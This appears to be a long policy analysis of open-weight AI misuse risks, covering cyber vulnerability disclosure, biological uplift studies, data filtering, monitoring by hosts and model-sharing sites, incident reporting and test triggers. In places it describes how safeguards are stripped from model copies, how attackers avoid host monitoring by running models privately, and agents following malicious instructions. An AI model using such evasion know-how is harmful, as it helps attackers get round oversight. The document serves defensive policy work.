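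Early access has since widened. OpenAI also gives vetted users access to its models for security work. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). That month it recruited 11 firms to help protect operational technology, the computers that run factories and utilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

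Anthropic currently waits 90 days after reporting a flaw to maintainers before publishing it. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it will wait 30 days if they are serious and 45 if they are not, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months.

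The ledger offers some support for this. It listed two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 in November, over a fifth of its public entries. But some may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice, and the sudden jump suggests the company updated many entries at once.

The new policy increases the risk for users who patch slowly, because Anthropic will publish the full technical details 30 days after a patch is released instead of 45. If installation follows the optimistic pattern in the example, 62% of organisations would still be exposed after 30 days, compared with 48% after 45. The extra exposure may matter less than it seems, because even without those details, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch changed, then use a model like GLM-5.3-Flash to write the exploit cheaply.

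### Gold Eagle

On 14 July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to organise the large number of vulnerability reports. It collects reports from government and industry, decides which flaws are most urgent and tells defenders how to respond. President Trump had ordered its creation by executive order on 2 June. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it, and companies take part voluntarily.

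Gold Eagle also aims to stop several organisations from scanning the same code, which would help if duplicates are as common as the ledger suggests. Ranking flaws by urgency could save maintainers time as well. But the announcement doesn't mention paying anyone to write or install patches, and says the programme uses the government's existing powers and resources. The White House said Gold Eagle had begun taking in reports, but didn't say how many flaws it had received or helped to fix.

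When the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse launched, it was unclear who could use it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the government had not explained how private companies would join or what rules would govern information sharing. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a summary by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, added that the system was not open to the public and might serve only the government and critical infrastructure. In that case, a dental practice or a small manufacturer might benefit only if its software suppliers took part.

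### Protection that works against any model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has urged organisations to invest in basic security measures and use AI in their defences. AISI repeated that advice when it measured the lag. Anthropic pointed Glasswing's readers to the basic controls recommended by the NCSC and the American standards agency NIST, because these controls don't depend on any one patch arriving in time.

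Strong authentication is probably the best value. It requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a physical key, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. More than two thirds of the breaches in Verizon's study began with something other than an exploited flaw, so perfect patching would not have prevented that first step. Codes sent by text message are a weaker form of proof, because a caller can trick an employee into reading one out.

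Separating networks limits what an intruder can reach. If a hospital's scanners can't communicate with its office computers, an attacker who tricks a receptionist still has to find another way to reach the scanners. This also protects machines that can't be patched. But separation takes planning and makes work less convenient, and over the years staff tend to open connections that nobody closes.

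Lohn's model of layered defence gives an idea of how much such measures could help. For the firm with only two layers, a third would cut the chance of a breach from 64% to 34%, and a fourth to 16%. The calculation assumes the layers fail independently, which they often don't. An attacker who steals an administrator's account may be able to switch off several layers at once.

Memory-safe programming languages prevent flaws in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Rewriting old code in such a language used to be too expensive for most projects. Anthropic lists such rewrites among the jobs that models like Mythos Preview can now help with. The rewritten program can still contain other kinds of mistakes, and its users still have to install it.

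A company that can restore its files from backups has less reason to pay a ransom to unlock them. The backups have to be somewhere an intruder can't delete them, and someone has to test that they work. Backups don't keep intruders out, and they don't help if the intruder threatens to publish stolen data.

AI can also help detect intruders, as it did when Hugging Face was broken into in July. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes systems that look for unusual behaviour in networks and accounts, sort the alerts and help staff contain an attack. But attackers can design their software to fool these systems, and false alarms can overwhelm the staff who respond to them. A bank might have a team to check every alert, while a small firm would have to pay an outside service or ignore most of them.

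### Whether AI will favour defenders

Anthropic hopes that programmes like Glasswing will give defenders a permanent advantage. It argues that developers will use AI to catch flaws before releasing a program, leaving fewer for attackers to find. The developer sees the code first and can scan every version, while an attacker usually has to wait for the release. Several Glasswing partners already run such checks. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, each one the developer removes leaves fewer for anyone to exploit.

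The Firefox results fit this hope but don't confirm it. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. That could mean Mozilla has now removed most of the flaws a model can find, or that the next model will find ten times as many again. Mozilla could test this by scanning the same code with each new model on the same budget. If each scan found fewer serious flaws than the last, there would be fewer left to find.

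Even if software improves, organisations that run old versions may end up worse off. Attackers can learn from each patch where a flaw was, and models are making it easier to turn that information into an exploit. Fixing thousands of flaws therefore protects only the organisations that install the patches, and gives attackers thousands of clues about how to attack the rest. Mosk's results for large firms with early access are encouraging, but they don't settle whether organisations that run old versions will be worse off, because Mosk could not see who had installed the patches.

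By the autumn, little public evidence suggested that GLM-5.3 had caused a wave of attacks. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. CrowdStrike then found that the South Korean banks' attacker had used it, though not as the main tool. The scarcity of reported attacks is weak evidence that defenders are ahead, because a month or two is a short time and a private copy of a model leaves few traces.

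The security gap between organisations will most likely widen over the next few years. A browser maker with its own security team and automatic updates can gain from AI almost immediately. A town council with one part-time technician still has 43-day-old patches to install, and now more of them, while attackers can probe its systems more easily. The council will eventually benefit from better software, but only when it replaces what it has.

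### Who would pay for wider coverage

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, which is about 0.1% of the total even if only 200,000 need access. The later tiers and OSS Scanner reach more of them, but fixing vulnerabilities takes more than access to a model.

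Checking the backlog would be fairly cheap. If each of the 31,590 unchecked candidates took a specialist one day, at $800 a day, the bill would be about $25 million. The time and the daily rate are both guesses, but even four times that total would be only 2% of the $5 billion programme to remove Huawei equipment. AI developers are the obvious ones to pay, because their models produce the reports and their business benefits from the publicity. Finding enough specialists would be harder than funding the work.

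Maintainers need lasting help, but Anthropic offers those who qualify six months of free access to Claude. It has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers deal with bug reports. Large companies have a strong interest in funding maintainers because their products depend on open-source software, which they use without paying for it. But each company can wait for the others to pay, which is one reason the work is underfunded.

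Getting patches installed would cost far more. If 200,000 small organisations each needed $10,000 a year of outside help, again a guess, the total would be $2 billion a year. Suppliers could remove much of that cost by making updates automatic and turning on strong authentication by default, because one company would do work that thousands of customers now do separately or not at all. Suppliers would probably pass some of their expense on through higher prices.

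Some old equipment will remain vulnerable because no supplier will update it. Hospitals, water companies and local governments often can't afford to replace it. The people who depend on them would bear much of the harm from an attack, which is a good reason to help with public money. Gold Eagle came with no new budget for this. A small water company that received one of its warnings would still have to find someone to install the patch and the money to pay them.

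## Biological and other misuse, where defence works differently

A company can close a software flaw by installing a patch, while people stay vulnerable to a new disease until someone develops a vaccine or treatment and gets it to them. Biology therefore provides the best argument for keeping some models unpublished. But as with hacking tools, nobody can recall published weights, and models from other countries can replace Chinese ones.

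### What open models know about biology

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on questions from SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. The questions test practical knowledge that is mostly useful for ordinary research, though some of it could help someone make a weapon.

| Subject of the questions | Human experts | Kimi K3 | Beam |
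|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Virology methods | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% |

Three of the expert figures are slightly too high, because for those tests SecureBio gives a score that beats the average or median expert. The virology figure is the experts' actual score.

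All 13 models beat the experts on the human pathogens test, and the lowest scored 48.3%. The 13 included American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. An attacker who lost access to every Chinese model could still download an American one that outscores experts on this test. Losing access would matter more for advanced research problems, where K3 came first and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max second.

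Open models rarely refuse such questions. Beam declined 4.9% of the advanced research problems, and only one of the other models declined more. An independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, found that it had similar dual-use ability to leading closed models but refused fewer requests. People whom the closed models turn away therefore gained more from K2.5's release than a comparison of scores suggests. Neither result shows that anyone could turn the answers into a weapon.

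### Whether people do better with a model's help

The largest laboratory trial found little benefit from AI for beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. About half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

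Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The trial also gave participants a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

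In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and found another reason for caution. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials for one task. Only 12 of them (21%) completed it, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%.

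Wrong advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Some of the people who received bad advice might have failed at the lab work even with good advice. But K3 was about three months behind the best closed models when it came out in July 2026, so it is well ahead of the models in the trial. The trial's result is therefore weak evidence that K3 would be equally unhelpful.

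Models help beginners much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so novices might score higher with practice at using them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

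The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also concludes from the two studies that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that the software built around a model can make the model more capable and draw out help it would otherwise refuse to give.

Reflection ran a smaller trial in which 20 people planned biological work with either Beam or Kimi K3, and found that Beam gave novices no material advantage over K3. The trial measured the risk Beam adds when K3 is already available, not how much K3 adds to an internet search. It was also too small to detect a modest difference, and such differences can add up over several releases.

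There is much less evidence about trained people, who already have the manual skills that beginners lack. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants researchers to pilot studies of experts now because these studies will be substantially harder to design. It also recommends repeating trials about every six months, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them, not money.

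In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. That wording does not establish whether any of these scientists intended harm. But Anthropic could notice them and cut off their access, which Moonshot could not have done if they had been running K3 privately.

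Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, think people rely too much on attackers' inexperience. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. Nine of the 153 beginners completed its core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience stopped most of them but not all.

Even a large benefit to novices might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This is only their judgement, but it makes sense if an attacker also needs materials, time and the intention to kill.

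### What a delay is worth in biology

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Making enough doses and vaccinating people took much longer. By comparison, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious software flaws counted in Anthropic's May figures. Software defenders can also use a closed model to look for flaws before an open model can find them. Vaccine developers don't know which disease an attacker would choose and can't prepare for all of them.

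A four-month delay is therefore worth less as preparation time in biology than in software. It helps mainly by giving attackers four fewer months with the model. That could still matter a great deal, because a disease spreads to people the attacker never targeted, and one successful attack could kill far more people than almost any cyberattack. Those deaths could not be reversed the way a hospital's lost files can be restored from a backup.

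Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills a million people by one in 10,000. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, and a four-month delay would avoid about 33 of them. If the added chance were one in ten million, the delay would avoid about 0.03 deaths. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. When the evidence is this poor, there is a reason to err towards delay, because a government can allow a harmless model's release later but can't undo the release of a dangerous one.

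Delay also leads to deaths if it holds up medical research. But many researchers could use a closed model in the meantime, so the number of deaths should be small if closed services don't block legitimate biology.

These arguments apply only before publication, so they don't support an American ban on K3. The case for restriction is strongest for an unpublished model that would give people substantially more help than any open model already does.

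*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. It points out that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Those safeguards included real-time monitoring, which developers cannot do on downloaded copies of an open model. These decisions suggest a practical standard that releasing an open model is hard to justify if a closed model of equal ability needs such safeguards. Moonshot would have had trouble defending the release of K2.5 under that standard.

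### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer may be able to publish a model more safely by using software to find and remove dangerous material, such as documents about biological weapons, from the data before training. The model should then contain little information about those subjects.

Filtering training data holds up better against later retraining than trying to make a finished model forget what it learned, because a little fine-tuning can undo the forgetting. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities.

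That experiment is encouraging, but K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the model it tested (2,800 / 6.9 ≈ 406). A larger model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology, and a well-funded attacker could retrain it on more text. Developers also can't be sure of finding every dangerous document in a training set that may contain trillions of tokens.

The biggest weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it is given to read. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that O'Brien's filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A model with web access might find such documents itself. Filtering may still help, because human experts search more effectively than beginners and the same could be true of models. Nobody appears to have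 tested this on large models doing complex work.

Bengio and colleagues find filtering training data more promising against complex tasks, such as weapons development, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. It is poorly suited to preventing hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as repairing software. In biology, a developer can remove a narrow body of material and leave most of the science, although the boundary is hard to draw and virologists would lose some useful knowledge.

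Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering can't make K3 or GLM-5.3 safer now that they have already been trained. It isn't standard practice among American developers either. Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from Beam's data, but postponed filters aimed at individual harms until future models.

### Defences outside the model

Other defences work whichever model an attacker uses. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of such defences. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state programme. Restricting models would also do less against a state, because one with its own laboratories and scientists has less need of K3.

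**Screening of DNA orders.** Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens orders compares each one with known dangerous sequences and has an expert examine any match. It is better to intervene with DNA suppliers than with the model, because there are far fewer suppliers than people who can download the model, and a supplier can refuse an order before shipping it.

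The law doesn't yet make full use of that advantage. Under a 2024 American framework, researchers with federal funding had to buy from companies that screen, but other buyers did not. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In September 2026 Gounder, a physician, still described gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules on risky research, and saw no legal guardrails against the kind of use that Anthropic had blocked voluntarily. Britain's guidance on screening is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025.

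A DNA supplier that screens carefully loses business to one that doesn't, and a buyer it refuses can go elsewhere. Some laboratories also own machines that make DNA on site, so the rules need to cover the makers of those machines. Screening software will also have to improve, and SecureBio already tests whether AI agents can get around it.

Suppliers can run **customer checks**, asking who a buyer is, where they work and why they need the material. This should stop many lone attackers, who have no laboratory to name. It would do less against a scientist employed at a recognised institution, and the people Anthropic blocked were scientists. Suppliers could share reports of suspicious buyers, but they would need legal protection, and rules to stop a mistaken report from shutting an honest researcher out of the whole market.

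**Disease surveillance.** Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If ten cases double every week, there are 160 after four weeks and 2,560 after eight, so a health service that detects the outbreak four weeks earlier faces one sixteenth as many cases. Hospitals can test patients with unexplained illnesses, and laboratories can look for pathogens in sewage. International rules require governments to report serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization, but governments can only report outbreaks they have detected. The United States left the organisation in January 2026, which makes cooperation harder.

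**Stockpiles and protective equipment.** Masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen before. They are the closest thing in biology to the basic security measures that protect a network whichever AI model an attacker uses. A vaccine stockpile helps only against diseases planners expected. Stockpiles also need steady funding, because equipment expires. The American stockpile was short of masks when Covid arrived, partly because the government had not fully replaced those it used in the 2009 flu pandemic.

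Building these defences would take years, much longer than the lag between closed and open models. That strengthens the case for holding back a dangerous release, but also for starting now, since a delay of a few months achieves little if governments don't use it. Compulsory DNA screening is probably the best place to begin, because it needs legislation and some inspectors, whereas new vaccines and better ventilation need large public investments.

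### Fraud and abusive images

Open models already help people commit fraud and make sexual images without consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes such harms as well documented but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are. That makes it hard to estimate how much harm any one model adds or a countermeasure prevents.

Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues. A ban on K3, GLM and DeepSeek's language models would not affect those generators. Developers can add hidden labels to AI-made images, but Tse and colleagues point out that users of open models can remove the labelling or run the model without it.

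Criminal law applies whichever tool the offender used. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against people who shared AI-generated child abuse images. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal limits how far an image spreads on large platforms, but it comes after the victim has been harmed and doesn't delete private copies.

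Payment rules can make fraud less damaging even when a model writes the scammer's messages. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making certain bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. Victims have recovered most of the money lost in the cases the rule covers. However, the rule doesn't cover international transfers, and refunding a victim doesn't take the money back from the criminal.

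## Monitoring hosts, deployments and incidents

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that once weights are public, the developer can no longer see how people use them. Others can still see part of that use. Model-sharing sites record which accounts uploaded a file, hosting companies know who pays for the chips, and firms that build on a model can record where it runs. The victim of an attack has any evidence the intruder left behind.

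### Model-sharing sites

Hugging Face and ModelScope can record how often people download a model, from which network addresses, and who uploaded each version. These records give a rough idea of how fast a model is spreading, but they don't identify attackers.

The files themselves are more informative, because the site can run them. To find copies without safeguards, a site could send each model 100 clearly harmful requests. Based on the House report's refusal rates for GLM-5.3, as Bot Mutiny gives them, the original model would refuse about 95 and an altered copy three to six. That difference is big enough to identify an altered copy whatever its uploader has called it. At about $2 per chip per hour, an hour on 64 chips costs $128, so a site could afford to test the largest and most popular uploads, though hardly all of them.

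Safety researchers also study altered models, so a site might keep a copy that failed the test but require people to request access. Tse and colleagues see customer checks by sharing sites and hosts as one of the main options left after a model's release. They also warn that restrictions on its use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

An attacker can evade a hosting site's monitoring by downloading the original GLM-5.3, removing its safeguards on their own computer and never uploading the result. The site would have a record of only one ordinary download.

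### Tracing a model's descent

To find the altered copies of a model, a site has to know which uploads descend from it. Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and uploaders choose whether to name the parent model. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on identifying models from samples of their weights, cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap in several ways:

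| What the tester has | What the tester looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's public description | Names of other models | Names the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 cases |
| The probabilities the model gives to chosen texts | Effects of training that a child inherits from its parent | Picks the right parent 74% of the time |
| Both models' weights | Shared structure | Separated all descendants from unrelated models |

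The first result, from *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), probably overstates how well the method works, because a benchmark can include only models whose parent someone has recorded.

The second method works because fine-tuning makes a model treat its training text as more probable, and later versions keep some of that effect. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tested it on 25 family trees of models. The 74% figure applies when the tester has the fine-tuning examples, which an attacker would not hand over. Using similar examples instead also worked, and on average still did better than comparing the models' answers.

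Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compared the weights directly. Their score still worked after they disguised a model's weights without changing its behaviour, and it correctly classified ten public Llama 2 models, three as related and seven as unrelated. The tested models were small or old, and the method needs two models of compatible design. It also treats a distilled model as unrelated, because distillation copies behaviour, not weights. The method might therefore confirm that Cursor's Composer 2 descends from Kimi, but it could not show whether Moonshot distilled Fable 5.

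A site could use such a tool on a large scale, since the one in *modelDNA* reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights, roughly 1% to 2% of a typical file. But the paper treats a false accusation as the worst mistake the tool can make, and even a low error rate would produce many at this scale. If a tool linked one unrelated model in 1,000 to GLM-5.3, it would wrongly flag about 2,900 models across Hugging Face. If GLM-5.3 had 3,000 real descendants, almost half of the matches would be false. The site should examine a match more closely before removing anything.

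Tracing can identify a model only if someone already has the file. It would be useful against attackers mainly after an arrest, when police could work out which model a suspect had renamed.

### Cloud and hosting companies

Hosts see more than anyone else outside the attacker's group, but how much they see depends on what they sell. Bengio and colleagues describe monitoring a system's hardware, incoming requests, internal computations and outputs. A company that runs K3 for its customers could in principle monitor all four. A company that only rents out chips usually can't see the requests, and some recent AI chips keep data encrypted while processing it, so even the machine's owner can't read it.

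Customer checks can work without anyone reading requests. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who might be training a large model useful for cyberattacks. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 doesn't need to train a large model, so the reporting rule would miss them. Identity checks could still deter people who would have to use their own name, and would give police a starting point for an investigation, but groups that use stolen accounts or front companies would pass them.

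A rule could apply only to large rentals, such as 64 chips or more, which would exempt most students and small firms. It would cover people who want to run K3 at full speed. But someone could probably run GLM-5.3-Flash on about eight chips, and a threshold low enough to include rentals that small would also cover a great many ordinary customers.

Abuse detection looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a new account that pays with a stolen card or a rented machine that probes thousands of unrelated addresses. Suppose a host has a million customers, 100 of whom are attackers. A detector that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other customers would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. If the host closed every flagged account automatically, about 11 out of 12 of the customers it cut off would be innocent. One full-time employee spending an hour on each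 case would need about 27 weeks to check them all.

An attacker can make detection harder by running the model with one company and sending the attack through another. The first company sees a customer using a language model, and the second sees suspicious traffic but not what produced it. Sharing the payment details and network addresses of banned accounts would help companies connect the model use to the attack. It would also stop a banned customer from simply signing up with another host. An attacker who buys chips can run the model without a host, so no hosting company can monitor how they use it.

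### Organisations that use the models

The House committees found Chinese models hard to track in American companies because companies can use downloaded weights without a commercial relationship with the developer. The committees' report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". According to Smalley and Bot Mutiny, the 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

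Much of the groundwork for the bill of materials exists. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for AI, which add to those for ordinary software. The guidance is voluntary, but it may help companies meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) describes separate guidance for all software, which urges organisations to request these lists from suppliers as well as produce their own.

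A useful entry would list the model and its version, the model it descends from, the product that contains it and the machines it runs on. It would also include a hash of the file so staff could confirm the entry was accurate. CNAS reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. A bank can act on that warning within hours if it knows which of its products use DeepSeek. Without a list, it would have to ask every supplier, and some suppliers wouldn't know.

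Lists also depend on suppliers being honest about which models they built on. Anysphere knew that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but its customers found out from an outsider. A buyer could ask for the right to have an independent tester compare the model's weights with those of known models, which would reveal an undisclosed base model without making the supplier publish its own.

A company's list of the AI services its programs use can help expose an attacker. The malware that Ukraine found in 2025 sent its requests to a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face. If none of an office's listed programs use Hugging Face, a computer that suddenly contacts it is worth checking. This doesn't work when the attacker runs the model on their own machine and it sends only ordinary commands.

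### Disclosure as a monitoring tool

The plan Reuters reported in November would require companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. John Moolenaar called disclosure "an important step in managing the potential risks" from the spread of those models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

A disclosure rule would do almost nothing to help monitor misuse. People who misuse models would not publish a notice, and a list of firms that use Qwen lawfully doesn't help anyone find those people. For the best-known companies, the rule would mostly repeat public information, since Reuters could already name Airbnb's Qwen agent, the Kimi model behind Composer 2 and DoorDash's use of Kimi.

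Customers might learn something from smaller firms' notices and could then ask where their data goes, but they couldn't find that out from a notice with only "we use Qwen" in it. Airbnb runs Qwen through American providers, while another firm might send the same kind of data to a service in China. A rule meant to inform customers would need to make firms disclose where the model runs, and it would make more sense if it applied to models from every country.

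Public notices could also help attackers a little. Someone who knows which open model answers a company's customers can download the same model and practise tricking it in private. A confidential list given to CISA would avoid this and give officials more information, because it could include the model's version and the systems that depend on it. The notices are probably meant to be public more to embarrass companies into switching models than to help with monitoring, since a confidential list would not put that pressure on them.

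### Victims and incident reports

When an attacker runs a model privately, only the victim has evidence of the attack. The victim's logs can show signs of a model, such as an intruder working day and night without a pause, trying thousands of steps, or using passwords that never existed, which a model may have invented. But each sign could have another explanation, since ordinary scanning tools are also fast and human attackers also try wrong passwords.

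Even good logs rarely show which model was used in an attack. Hugging Face had detailed logs of its July break-in and many staff who understand AI, yet it did not know at first whose models were behind it. Watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text as AI-generated, would seldom help. Bengio and colleagues note that people can remove or forge them, and the victim of an intrusion usually sees commands and network traffic but little of the model's writing.

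In South Korea, the models' names came from the attacker's own files, and most victims never see such files. An incident report should therefore record how anyone knows that AI was involved, and "unknown" should be an acceptable answer. Otherwise companies will guess, and official counts will include their guesses. If there is evidence of a specific model, the report should give its name and version and say whether the attacker used a hosted service or a private copy. Officials need that last detail to know whether they can ask a company to close an account.

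Several reporting channels exist, but each covers only part of what officials need:

- A 2022 American law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24, once CISA's detailed rules are in force. It covers attacks whatever tool the attacker used.
- California has required developers of the most heavily trained AI models to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office since January 2026, and the public can report them too. For misuse, the law is aimed at catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The theft of 100,000 bank records would not come close.
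- The EU's code of practice expects developers of the most capable models, including open ones, to track and report serious incidents. The developer of an open model will often be among the last to hear of one.
- The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts reports from anyone but draws mostly on news stories, so it misses attacks that victims keep quiet.

The United States and China have also announced a channel between their governments for AI incidents. For open models, the simplest improvement would be to add a few questions about AI to the reports victims already make to CISA and its foreign counterparts. A separate form would give staff another task during an attack, and many would skip it.

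In the first days after an attack, sharing technical details matters more than naming the model. The attacker in South Korea broke into several banks and other financial firms within days. If the first bank to notice had shared the attacker's network addresses and the traces of ARTEX that day, some of the others might have blocked the same intruder. The House committees call the South Korean attacks an early warning, and some of their recommendations concern sharing threat information and strengthening defences. A separate bill would have NIST write guidance against distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

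Companies hesitate to share information about attacks because a report can lead to lawsuits, fines or bad publicity. A 2015 US law gives them some legal protection when they share technical details of an attack, but it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress renewed it temporarily. Regulators could promise not to use a report as evidence for a fine if the company files it promptly. That would weaken the pressure on careless firms, so regulators should still be able to fine them for the poor security that led to the breach.

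### Testing new releases

Government testers can download an open model and examine it without its developer's permission. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for K3 four days before its weights came out. But when CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model, about 20 days after its weights came out, altered versions had been online for more than two weeks.

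Three days is enough for a fixed set of exploit tasks, which testers can run in parallel, but probably not for a careful study of a long attack. A short first assessment followed by a fuller one a month later would serve defenders better than either alone. Testers should also assess updates and smaller versions. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training or tools. GLM-5.3 shows why, since its exploit score more than doubled though its base model did not change.

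The US government is working on its own tests. A June 2026 executive order told three departments to develop a classified process for measuring AI cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access to leading models, as a subcommittee chairman explained in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the government withheld all 30 records it found about its pre-release review framework. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but the warning level and the expected response should be public because a hospital can't prepare for a level it has never heard of.

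### What should trigger action

A test score is useful only if somebody has agreed in advance what to do about it. One workable set of triggers would be:

| Signal | Who would see it first | Who should act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| An open model completes at least 10% of ExploitGym's tasks, or a 32-step range in at least three of ten runs | CAISI, UK AISI or the developer | CISA and the NCSC warn organisations and shorten deadlines for urgent patches |
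| A version that runs on eight chips reaches the same level | CAISI or independent testers | The same agencies assume that ordinary criminals have it |
| A copy of such a model without safeguards appears | The sharing site | The site limits access and tells CAISI, which tests the copy |
| Several new accounts attack outside systems with the same tool | Hosting companies | Hosts suspend the accounts after review and alert each other and the police |
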